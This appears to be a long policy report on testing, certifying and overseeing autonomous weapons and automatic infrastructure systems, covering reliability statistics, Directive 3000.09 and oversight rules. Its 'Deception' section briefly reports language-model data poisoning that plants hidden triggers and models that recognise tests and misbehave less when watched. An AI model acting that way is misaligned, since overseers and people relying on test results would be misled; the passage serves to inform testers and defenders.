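Rate limits, delays and agreements reduce the harm from a wrong action. Whoever switches on a machine-speed system also needs to know how often it is likely to act wrongly, and that requires evidence gathered before it enters service.

### What the tests have to show

A testable claim about reliability gives an error rate, the conditions in which it holds and who is operating the machine, so "the system is 99.9 per cent reliable" is too vague. For a ship's close-in gun, a testable claim might be that on open sea, at least 100 km from any airliner route, the gun and a trained crew will wrongly fire at fewer than 1 in 1,000 friendly aircraft that come within reach. The gun needs a separate claim about the share of missiles it misses, because a gun that never fired would meet the first claim.

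The claim covers the crew because people can catch the machine's mistakes or add their own. Suppose the gun alone would fire at 1 in 100 friendly aircraft, and the crew switches it to standby before 9 in 10 friendly aircraft arrive. Together they would fire at 1 in 1,000, but only if the two kinds of failure are unrelated. A damaged jet with a broken radio is harder for the crew to learn about and may also be more likely to fly like a missile. Multiplying the two rates would then make the gun and crew look safer than they are, so testers have to test them together.

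### The rule of three

If a system's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives an upper bound on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The confidence level means that a system with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of completing all n trials without a failure. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 100 takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing one below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

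The developers of the F-16's ground-collision system recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. By the rule, if the pull-ups were independent, the failure rate is below about 1 in 560. The program that kept the X-62A within its limits succeeded at all 14 test points, which is compatible with a failure rate as high as 19 per cent.

Any failure greatly increases the number of test runs needed. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the same reasoning to programs that learn by trial and error. To show with 90 per cent confidence that a simulated robot fails less than 5 per cent of the time, testers need 45 runs without a failure. With one failure they need 77 runs in total, and with ten they need 306. Testers should fix the number of runs beforehand, because someone who keeps going until the result looks good will eventually get a lucky streak.

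Live missile tests cannot supply these numbers, because 30,000 trials at one shot a week would take almost 600 years. Each shot also uses up a target and usually an interceptor, and needs a cleared range.

Repeating a convenient test may add no evidence. If testers fly 300 different approaches 100 times each, and each approach gives the same result every time, they have 300 independent trials, not 30,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) calculates the minimum confidence an assessor should have when tests may be related in this way, with examples from nuclear protection systems and self-driving cars.

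### Evidence from other tests

Engineers can run millions of simulated trials, including attacks too dangerous to stage. But 30,000 runs without a failure show only how the system performs in the simulator. If the simulated radar never loses a track in rain, the trials will not show how the system responds when the real radar does. Engineers therefore need some live tests to check the simulator before they rely on it for the remaining tests.

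Recordings of real radar data or network traffic include oddities that nobody would think to simulate. However, they contain only what happened, so replaying them cannot show how an enemy would have reacted to a different response. The recorded data may also be poor. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) examines what an assessor can claim when it is unclear which kinds of failure occurred. In one calculation with two failures, the most cautious answer is no confidence at all, however many correct classifications follow.

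A formal proof shows mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input. It suits small components, such as the logic that should block every launch while a hold-fire switch is on. A proof does not show whether the specification is a good one. Engineers could have proved that Patriot's software correctly applied its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the software would still have misclassified the Tornado.

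In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make the system fail, using decoys, jamming or malicious code. This is probably the quickest way to find serious weaknesses. It doesn't measure how often the system will fail in use, though, because the attacks are not a random sample of the conditions it will face. If the testers find nothing, the system may be strong, or they may have lacked time or skill.

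In operational trials, an ordinary crew uses the system in realistic conditions, so these trials provide the best evidence of how people and machine perform together. They are expensive and therefore few. Crews who know a test is coming are also more alert than they would be after three quiet months at sea.

Aegis crews test their doctrine statements on live data without letting them fire. Silent running tests an entire new system in the same way, while the existing system stays in control. A ship whose radar follows 500 aircraft a day would collect 30,000 cases in two months. That could support a claim of fewer than 1 false alarm in 10,000, provided the cases were independent, which they won't be if the same airliners pass every day. Almost all of the traffic is harmless, so two months would reveal very little about how often the system would miss a missile. Silent running also doesn't show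 how the crew would behave once the new system could fire.

### Putting the evidence together

A few live trials justify more confidence when other evidence already favours the system. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes how an assessor can start with a degree of confidence based on verification and simulation, then update it after failure-free use.

In a simplified example, engineers are 90 per cent confident that the failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and fear that it is otherwise 1 in 100. After 300 clean trials, their confidence should be

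0.9 × 0.9999^300 / (0.9 × 0.9999^300 + 0.1 × 0.99^300) ≈ 99.4%

If the rate they feared were 1 in 1,000 instead, the same trials would raise their confidence only to about 92 per cent. The trials readily expose a bad system but are poor at distinguishing a very good one from a fairly good one. The result also depends on the starting figure of 90 per cent, which should be based on how often similar systems with similar proofs turned out to be safe.

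An assurance case sets out this kind of reasoning in full. It is a structured argument that leads from the evidence to a safety claim. For the naval gun, the main claim might rest on three smaller ones:

- The gun wrongly fires at fewer than 1 in 100 friendly aircraft. The evidence is simulation, checked against live flights.
- The crew switches to standby in time for at least nine approaches in ten. The evidence is unannounced exercises.
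- The two failures rarely share a cause. The evidence is trials with damaged aircraft, broken radios and missing flight plans.

Laying out the argument makes its weakest part, here probably the last, easier to see and gives an independent reviewer specific claims to challenge. But people can write an assurance case to justify a decision they have already made. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft had a completed safety case when it caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

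### Safety integrity levels

Industry often states the required reliability as one of the four safety integrity levels defined in the international standard IEC 61508. The standard uses one scale for protection that has to act no more than about once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, and another for protection that acts more often or works continuously. The last column applies the rule of three to the first scale.

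| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour, if in frequent or continuous use | Clean trials needed to reach the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | About 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | About 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | About 3,000 |
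| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | About 30,000 |

Engineers choose the level based on the risk. If pressure in a tank rises dangerously once every ten years, and the owner will accept a burst once in 5,000 years, the shutdown system may fail at most once in 500 demands, which is level 2.

Testing alone cannot show that a system meets the highest level for continuous use, because that would take about 34,000 years of running without a failure. Engineers instead calculate hardware failure rates from records of individual parts, and add redundant channels where one channel is not enough. For software, the standard prescribes stricter design and checking methods at higher levels. These methods are sensible, but following them does not measure how often the finished program fails.

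The levels fit relays and reactors better than weapons. They usually describe one dangerous failure, such as not shutting down when the pressure rises, whereas a gun needs separate limits on how often it responds to a false alarm and how often it misses a real threat. A level also doesn't cover a badly chosen setting, such as a speed threshold so low that it includes airliners.

### What the Navy has tested on Aegis

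The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, known as DOT&E, judges whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program* for the 2024 fiscal year and DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program* for 2025 describe only a handful of trials at sea:

| Date | Ship | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | USS Carl M. Levin | Stand-ins for ballistic missiles and air threats, plus simulated attacks on a submarine | Followed the approved plan |
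| December 2023 | USS Winston S. Churchill | Tracking, with simulated missile attacks on a surface ship | Followed the approved plan |
| March 2024 | USS Jack H. Lucas | A ballistic missile target and a simulated interceptor | Radar and combat-system problems lost much of the intended data |
| March 2025 | USS Chosin | Tracking, partly while sharing radar data with USS Mustin | Problems in Aegis and the data-sharing network, and faults aboard the ship cut the test short |

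These trials involved several versions of Aegis, so their results cannot simply be added together. In its 2025 report, DOT&E judged one version "not currently operationally suitable" because of low reliability and availability. Its verdict on whether that version works against real threats is classified. There was too little data to judge effectiveness or resistance to cyberattack for the wider group of versions on older ships, or for the new version on the Jack H. Lucas.

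Much of the testing is late or still to come. In 2024 DOT&E reported that the Navy expected to finish testing the older group in fiscal 2025, but a year later the date had slipped to fiscal 2027. Testing of the newest version should end in fiscal 2028, about five years after the Navy took delivery of the first ship carrying it. The Navy doesn't expect to approve its computer test bed for assessing that version until 2028 either, so simulation can't make up for the shortage of live tests before then.

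Crews have used Aegis successfully in combat, and the evidence here doesn't show that it usually fails. But the public reports don't give its rate of wrong engagements, which an outsider would need to judge its automatic modes.

Outsiders may now learn even less, because DOT&E has moved its annual reports behind a login that requires a Defense Department card, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. That risk is real, but the Aegis reports already left performance details to classified versions. Withdrawing the rest also makes it harder for independent experts to notice that a test is two years late.

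### Certifying a system before buying it

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed in 2026 that military AI systems should have to pass certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. Developers would have to show that a system meets standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability. A document called a model card would list the training data and its gaps, the conditions under which testers had validated the system, its known failures, and the uses it was not certified for.

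The group mainly argues that a buyer has little influence over such things once the system is in service, because by then the developer has chosen the training data and the military depends on the product. The list of unsuitable uses would especially help a captain, who could compare it with the waters the ship is about to enter.

The group also wants a person to have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal attack, with waivers for commanders and exemptions for defences that must act sooner. Testers could check whether the delay helps by giving crews wrong recommendations and counting how many they catch with and without it.

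The published objections are to similar rules rather than to this proposal. In its *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026), the White House Office of Management and Budget opposed a section of the House defence bill that would require measures of things like the degree of "human involvement". It said that these are hard to define and that the approach would be "overly bureaucratic" and slow the delivery of weapons that save American lives. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth argued for speed more broadly in a memo quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, saying that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". According to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, the Navy adopts the same view in its AI strategy.

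The administration is right that human involvement is hard to quantify, but a certificate could rely on error rates, response times and the share of planted mistakes that a crew catches, which are all measurable. Delay deprives soldiers of a working defence only if the new system works, and the tests are meant to establish whether it does.

A more practical objection is that a weapon may not be finished when the Pentagon awards the contract, and a small company may have no access to missile ranges or military data. The Pentagon could instead pay for development first and require certification before anyone uses the system in real operations. This is compatible with recommendations from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress. GAO wants testers involved from the start and test plans that developers update as the product changes, with the help of digital twins,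 which are detailed computer models of a real system. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations.

Any such scheme needs enough testers. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that Hegseth ordered civilian posts at DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons testing office, cut from 126 to 30, and that 45 were in place by September 2025. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or ended. GAO (2026) concluded that the cuts limit how deeply and widely the office can check weapons. It identified this as a risk but did not identify a case of a faulty weapon reaching troops.

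Congress may write some testing and reporting requirements into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate committee draft with testing criteria for autonomous weapons and a central record of failures and near misses. The House passed its own bill in July 2026. It includes a programme for reporting AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Neither bill had become law by mid-October.

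### Unfamiliar inputs

Testers need to know where a learned model's training data came from, because the model's performance elsewhere is hard to predict. Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for finding objects in aerial images, was trained mainly on imagery of places such as Afghanistan. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, it was of little use for monitoring refugees in Ukraine after Russia's invasion until its developers added satellite images of Ukraine.

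An average score can hide this weakness. Suppose 100 of 10,000 test images show snow. A model that gets half of the snow images wrong and 99.5 per cent of the others right still scores 99 per cent overall. On a yes-or-no question, that model would do no better than guessing in snow. Testers should report results for each condition separately. They should also keep all data from at least one region or type of sensor out of training and use it for testing.

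### Deception

An enemy can make a rare failure common. Researchers have put pieces of tape on a stop sign and made an image classifier label it a speed limit sign. If a pattern that makes a model misclassify an image appears by chance in one image in a million, 30,000 random tests have only a 3 per cent chance of including it, but an enemy who knows the pattern can paint it on every vehicle. The rule of three then no longer applies, because the tests do not resemble the conditions of use.

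Attackers can also plant the weakness during training, through data poisoning. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 malicious documents could plant a hidden trigger in language models of very different sizes. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, so the result doesn't show that a more harmful trigger would be as easy to plant. A buyer should still ask both how well the model scored and who could have altered its training data.

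A system may also behave better in tests than in use. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. A language model could do something similar without anyone programming it to. In 2025 experiments, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models sometimes recognised a test and misbehaved less when they did. This is much less of a concern for a simple image classifier than for an AI agent that plans its own actions. Testers can reduce the problem by using real data and realistic timing, and by comparing the system's behaviour in tests with its behaviour during silent running.

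### Updates and monitoring

Thirty thousand failure-free trials of one version of a system do not establish that the next version is reliable. When engineers change one written rule, they can sometimes show which functions the change affects and retest only those. Retraining a neural network can change its response to any input, so engineers have to repeat every test. Evidence about a separate, unchanged safety monitor may still be valid, provided the monitor has been tested against the commands the new model sends it.

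Frequent updates limit how much reliability anyone can demonstrate. If a company releases a new model every month and can run 1,000 realistic trials in that time, it can't show a failure rate below about 1 in 330 from those trials. It might do better to release quarterly and test each version three times as much. Urgent security fixes can't wait that long, so they depend more on staged release.

Monitoring after deployment can reveal that conditions have changed even when the software has not. Suppose a classifier mislabelled 1 per cent of tracks in tests, and analysts later check the true identity of 1,000 tracks each month. They should expect about ten errors a month. Twenty or more would occur by chance in only about one month in 300, so the commander should restrict the system while engineers look for the cause. Counting errors works when they are common, but waiting for the count to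 rise is unacceptable when a failure happens once in 10,000 cases and kills people, so crews have to report near misses too.

### When to stop a deployment

A commander who expects an attack tonight may have to accept thinner evidence than a buyer with a year to spare, and can partly compensate by allowing automatic action only in a small area for a short time. Even so, any of these findings should stop a deployment until someone has dealt with it:

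- Nobody can state the expected rates of false alarms and misses, or the conditions in which they hold.
- The software or settings differ from the tested version in a way that could affect its decisions.
- The system has taken a dangerous action in a test, and engineers cannot explain why.
- Live results contradict the simulator that supplied most of the evidence.
- The crew performs worse with the system than without it, or misses most planted errors.
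- The system will meet places, weather or traffic that testers never tried, and it has no suitable fallback.
- Testers can trigger a wrong action with methods that a likely enemy could use.
- Nobody has the job of checking for errors after deployment, or the authority to switch the system off.

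## Approving the system and holding people to account

A bad test result stops a deployment only if someone has the authority to block it. For some American weapons that choose their own targets, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) gives that authority to three senior officials. The directive does not require a person in the loop, though many people believe it does, and guns like Phalanx can enter service without those officials' approval.

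### How Directive 3000.09 works

The procedure depends on two definitions. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous one engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A weapon that people can override still counts as autonomous, so the definition covers Phalanx in automatic mode and Aegis in its Auto-Special setting.

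An official with a proposed weapon would work through these steps:

1. Check that the directive applies. It leaves out cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed vehicles and munitions that an operator guides by hand.
2. Check whether the weapon is only ever semi-autonomous. If so, it needs no senior review and goes through the ordinary process for buying weapons.
3. Look for an exemption. The main one covers operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship or vehicle, or an installation with people in it, against time-critical or saturation attacks. The targets must be materiel, meaning equipment. Other exemptions cover the supervised defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles and the use of non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.
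4. If no exemption applies, get approval before formal development from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
5. Get approval again before anyone uses the weapon in operations. At this stage the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research.

The first review is largely about design and plans. The officials check, for example, that the weapon will finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, and will stop or get an operator's input if it can't. They also need a preliminary legal review and a test plan. At the second review they need results, including evidence that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. The deputy secretary of defence can waive both reviews if there is an urgent military need.

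| System | Status under the directive | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that fires automatically at missiles | Autonomous | No, if an operator supervises it |
| Sentry gun that fires automatically at people | Autonomous | Yes |
| Sentry gun for which a guard selects each target | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Drone that homes in on a tank its pilot selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Drone that searches an area for any tank of one model | Autonomous | Yes |
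| Software that isolates a computer or strikes back at an attacker | Outside the directive | No |

Exempt weapons still need realistic tests and a legal review, and officials must record why the exemption applies. All weapons under the directive must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" allows people to exercise this judgement beforehand, such as when a captain chooses the settings.

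The exemption is sensible for a gun that fires at missiles over an empty sea, but it also seems to cover Patriot, because the military normally counts aircraft as materiel, even when they carry people. Patriot's automatic mode contributed to the deaths of three allied airmen in 2003. Senior reviewers might have asked how Patriot's rules would work in crowded airspace.

The definition of "operator-supervised" also fits the fastest systems poorly. It requires a design that lets operators end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but the directive sets no minimum time for them to act. A captain with 67 seconds can stop an engagement in time. It is doubtful that a captain with six seconds could, and nobody can when a vehicle's active protection fires within milliseconds. An official who applied the definition strictly would have to send active protection to the senior review,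 unless the ability to switch it off beforehand counts as supervision.

A weapon that has passed the review needs another review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets, or the enemy's expected countermeasures, differ substantially from those the officials considered when they approved it. Someone therefore has to decide whether a retrained neural network differs substantially from the approved version.

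The directive aims to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" but gives no number. It also says this does not mean avoiding all risk by never firing. The officials who sign the approval therefore make the ethical choice behind the threshold formula, and they should put that choice in writing.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to the procedure.

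Annual reviews could help, because the directive has had only one major revision since 2012. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that it has never had a fixed revision cycle before. But the same memorandum calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and 90 days is a short time to rewrite a safety procedure. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the new text would prevent friendly fire. He also warned that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause an accident, in the hope that allies would then restrict American access to their bases.

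The Pentagon's 2023 definitions of autonomous weapons are an obvious candidate for change. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours updating them over replacing them, while CSIS would treat the whole chain of software from sensor to weapon as itself a weapon system. Suppose software proposes 300 targets in an hour and one officer approves them all, spending 12 seconds on each. Under the 2023 definitions, each strike is semi-autonomous as long as the officer keeps control over target selection, so no senior review is required. But 12 seconds may be too little time for the officer to do more than accept the software's choice.

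Military doctrine is also changing. Bloomberg reviewed a targeting manual that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. According to Bloomberg's story, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the manual's chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Such systems would move people from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That may be true of the department's AI tools, but it is not true of all its automatic weapons, since Phalanx needs no approval to fire.

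NSPM-11 makes commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use. It also requires that no software company be able to disable or materially change a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* links this requirement to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, an AI company that refused to let the military use its model in lethal autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats the Pentagon's rejection of those limits as a sign that it is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards.

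A commander has good reason not to want a supplier to be able to switch off a missile defence during an attack. But if suppliers cannot set limits, the government has to set them and be accountable for them. Vinh Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official who wrote the Council's assessment of this, wants Congress to put the revised weapons rules into law.

Outsiders can check little of this. In 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson refused to say which weapons had gone through the directive's review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The department was still disclosing little in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Congress now gets somewhat more information. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*,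 as reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws, requires the secretary to report any waiver within 30 days, with the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. The report may include a classified annex.

### Faster approvals for counter-drone weapons

In September 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up approvals for systems that stop drones. Under its terms, as ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports them:

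- lawyers should finish weapon reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need
- a service may not repeat another's safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk
- approvers should give interim permission when tests point to low or manageable risk
- anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation
- a request that gets no answer within 30 days goes to the secretary's office

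*Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a corrected version of the guidance followed in November. The Pentagon's announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, says the memo does not change the rules for using these systems or authorise any compromise on safety.

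A supervised gun that protects a base from drones would normally qualify for the exemption in Directive 3000.09. The main checks on it are therefore the ordinary safety and legal reviews, which the memo shortens.

The memo also reasonably tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. Suppose a base has a 2 per cent chance each month of a damaging drone attack, and a new system would stop half of them. Waiting three months for more tests would then allow an average of 0.03 attacks that the system would have stopped. If using the system at once carries a 10 per cent chance of an equally harmful accident that the tests would have prevented, the commander should wait. If earlier trials have already cut that chance to 1 per cent, the commander should accept interim approval. The calculation depends on an estimate of the accident risk, which hurried reviews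 make less reliable.

A person who must justify every refusal in writing will be tempted to approve. Requiring an equally specific signed statement for each approval, giving the error rates and the conditions of use, would remove that bias and take little extra time.

### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced a larger change, a proposed military command for drones and other uncrewed systems. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to reach an initial working capability by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

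The president can create the command under existing law but must notify Congress, and the Senate would have to confirm a four-star commander. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* adds that the budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may require legislation. A Senate draft would provide a similar command with its own budget line and operational test authority. House support looks doubtful, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

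One commander with a clear mission could make responsibility easier to trace than it is now, when drone programmes are scattered across the services. The risk is that the same organisation would both push to field weapons quickly and judge whether they work. An outside tester with access to the raw data would reduce that conflict of interest, but the Pentagon's independent testing office has lost most of its civilian posts.

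### What auditors found in ten AI projects

On 14 October 2026, GAO, the congressional auditor, reported on how the Pentagon applies its principles for responsible AI. Out of more than 300 projects, it surveyed officials about 10, whose uses include identifying targets and processing surveillance data. The principles include six tenets from a 2021 memo, among them oversight, verification and monitoring in use.

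| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Projects whose teams had identified risks in operational use | 6 of 10 |
| Projects whose requirements did not align with the tenets | 4 of 10 |
| Projects whose officials did not know if anyone would monitor them continuously after deployment | 3 of 10 |
| Planned responsible-AI efforts still incomplete in April 2026 | 29 of 64 |
| Filled posts in the Responsible AI Division in February 2026 | 3 of 10 |

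The first three figures come from KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), and the last two come from Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

A competent team should find risks, so the first figure is not necessarily bad news. The third is more worrying, because a rising error rate could go unnoticed. Most of the projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some were at an early stage. GAO selected the 10 projects, so the same proportions may not hold for the other 290 or so.

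A council meant to coordinate this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in four parts of the department told GAO that joint work could have eased problems they had during that gap. GAO recommended a formal charter for the council and more staff for the division, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. The Pentagon agreed, but had made neither change by 22 October. It had also told GAO it was unlikely to fill the vacancies while it reorganised the office.

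The tenets are also weak because they come from a memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that a memo is not a department instruction. Directive 3000.09 is stronger because officials can withhold approval under it.

### Legal reviews and British policy

Most countries are bound by Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. States review their own weapons and rarely publish the results, and only a minority are known to have a regular process.

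A lawyer can review a rifle once because its behaviour hardly changes. Whether an autonomous weapon is lawful depends on where a commander will use it and how its software classifies objects. A review of Phalanx for the open sea would be little help in judging its use in a harbour, and a review of a learned model may no longer apply after engineers retrain it. Lawyers therefore need to know the test conditions and error rates. Ten days may be enough for a review if that evidence is complete, but may be too short if they have to ask for more.

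Britain's policy, published in 2022, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can either supervise the weapon as it operates or control it through settings chosen beforehand, so they need not select each target. A House of Lords committee objected in 2023 that the government had no working definition of an autonomous weapon. The policy's flexibility lets a ship's gun fire without waiting for a person, but without a definition it is hard to tell which weapons would break the policy.

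### The Red Cross and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, the treaty would restrict the targets, area, duration and situations of use, and require that people be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off. A sentry gun that fires at people by itself would be banned, but a ship's gun that fires only at missiles, in a small area and for a short time, could probably comply.

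Governments have discussed such rules for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and works by consensus. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly calling for negotiations. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, then proposed that the convention's review conference in November open formal talks on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

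The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. On 21 November, the conference's members agreed to have experts draw up an instrument within two years and recommend whether it should be binding.

Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome of the talks a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair because members have agreed for the first time to draft a text, but any one of them can still block it. For now, commanders have only the general law of war and their own country's rules.

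### European rules for AI in infrastructure

The European Union's AI Act treats some AI as high-risk, including safety components that help run road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. The makers of these systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, override their output, and stop them in a safe state. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

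The Act calls for oversight that suits the system's risks, autonomy and context, but these duties do not require people to approve each action. For a program that closes a gas valve in 50 milliseconds, people would need to be able to set its limits beforehand, see what it did, and shut it down if it keeps making mistakes.

Many machine-speed systems in infrastructure fall outside these duties. The Act does not count a program as AI if it only follows rules that people wrote, which excludes an ordinary protective relay. It also leaves cybersecurity tools out of the definition of a safety component, so software that isolates hacked computers is not high-risk on that ground. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, but if a company sells a military program to a power station, the civilian use is covered.

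The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for the infrastructure systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and machinery.

### North American rules for automatic grid schemes

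Grid rules cover automatic action whether or not it involves AI. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid in the United States and most of Canada. One of them, PRC-012-2, covers remedial action schemes, which detect a specified condition and respond automatically, for example by disconnecting a generator when a major line fails.

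Before the owner switches on a new scheme, the reliability coordinator, which oversees the grid across a wide area, has four months to review the design, and the owner has to resolve any problems it finds. Planners must then re-examine the scheme at least every five years, including how it interacts with other automatic systems. The owner normally has to test it every six years. If the scheme operates, or fails to operate when it should have, the owner has 120 days to analyse what happened and must then correct any deficiency.

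These rules address some of the weaknesses behind the Iberian blackout, where compliant systems made each other worse and nobody had checked the non-compliant ones. They are also more specific than Directive 3000.09 about what happens after approval. The directive requires monitoring and new tests after changes, but it sets no regular date for re-examining an approved weapon and no deadline for explaining a wrong shot. A navy could adopt the five-year check and the 120-day deadline without slowing engagements.

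### What the logs must record

An inquiry can explain an automatic action only if the system recorded enough at the time. For a weapon, the minimum is probably:

- the software version and every active setting, with the name of the person who activated it and the time
- what each sensor reported, and whether the sensor was working
- how the software classified the object, how confident it was, and which rule led it to act
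- what the operators' screens showed
- every order and button press, including spoken orders
- a time for each entry, from one shared clock

Investigators used recordings from the Vincennes to check the crew's account of the airliner's flight. But without a record of what the screens showed, an inquiry may blame a crew for missing information that the system had but never displayed.

The shared clock matters because these events are so short. If the radar's clock is two seconds ahead of the gun's, a missile at 900 metres a second travels 1.8 km in that time, and nobody may be able to tell whether an officer pressed the stop button before or after the shot. Investigators of the 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada had to reconcile records from equipment with different clocks. NERC now requires many recorders on the grid to stay within two milliseconds of universal time.

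The log must also cover cases where the system did nothing, because they are needed to work out how often it is wrong. Five wrong alarms in a month is one for every 10 aircraft if the radar followed 50, but one for every 1,000 if it followed 5,000. Someone other than the crew and the manufacturer should hold a copy of the log, since both may have reasons to destroy it.

Current rules cover only some of the records needed to hold people to account. Directive 3000.09 calls for technology that the relevant personnel can audit, but does not specify what a log must contain. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and users must generally keep the logs for at least six months, which may be too short if a fault is rare. Under a Pentagon instruction that took effect in September 2026, teams that use AI to write or test code must record the models, versions and significant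 datasets, and they remain accountable for the code, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

### Who answers for what

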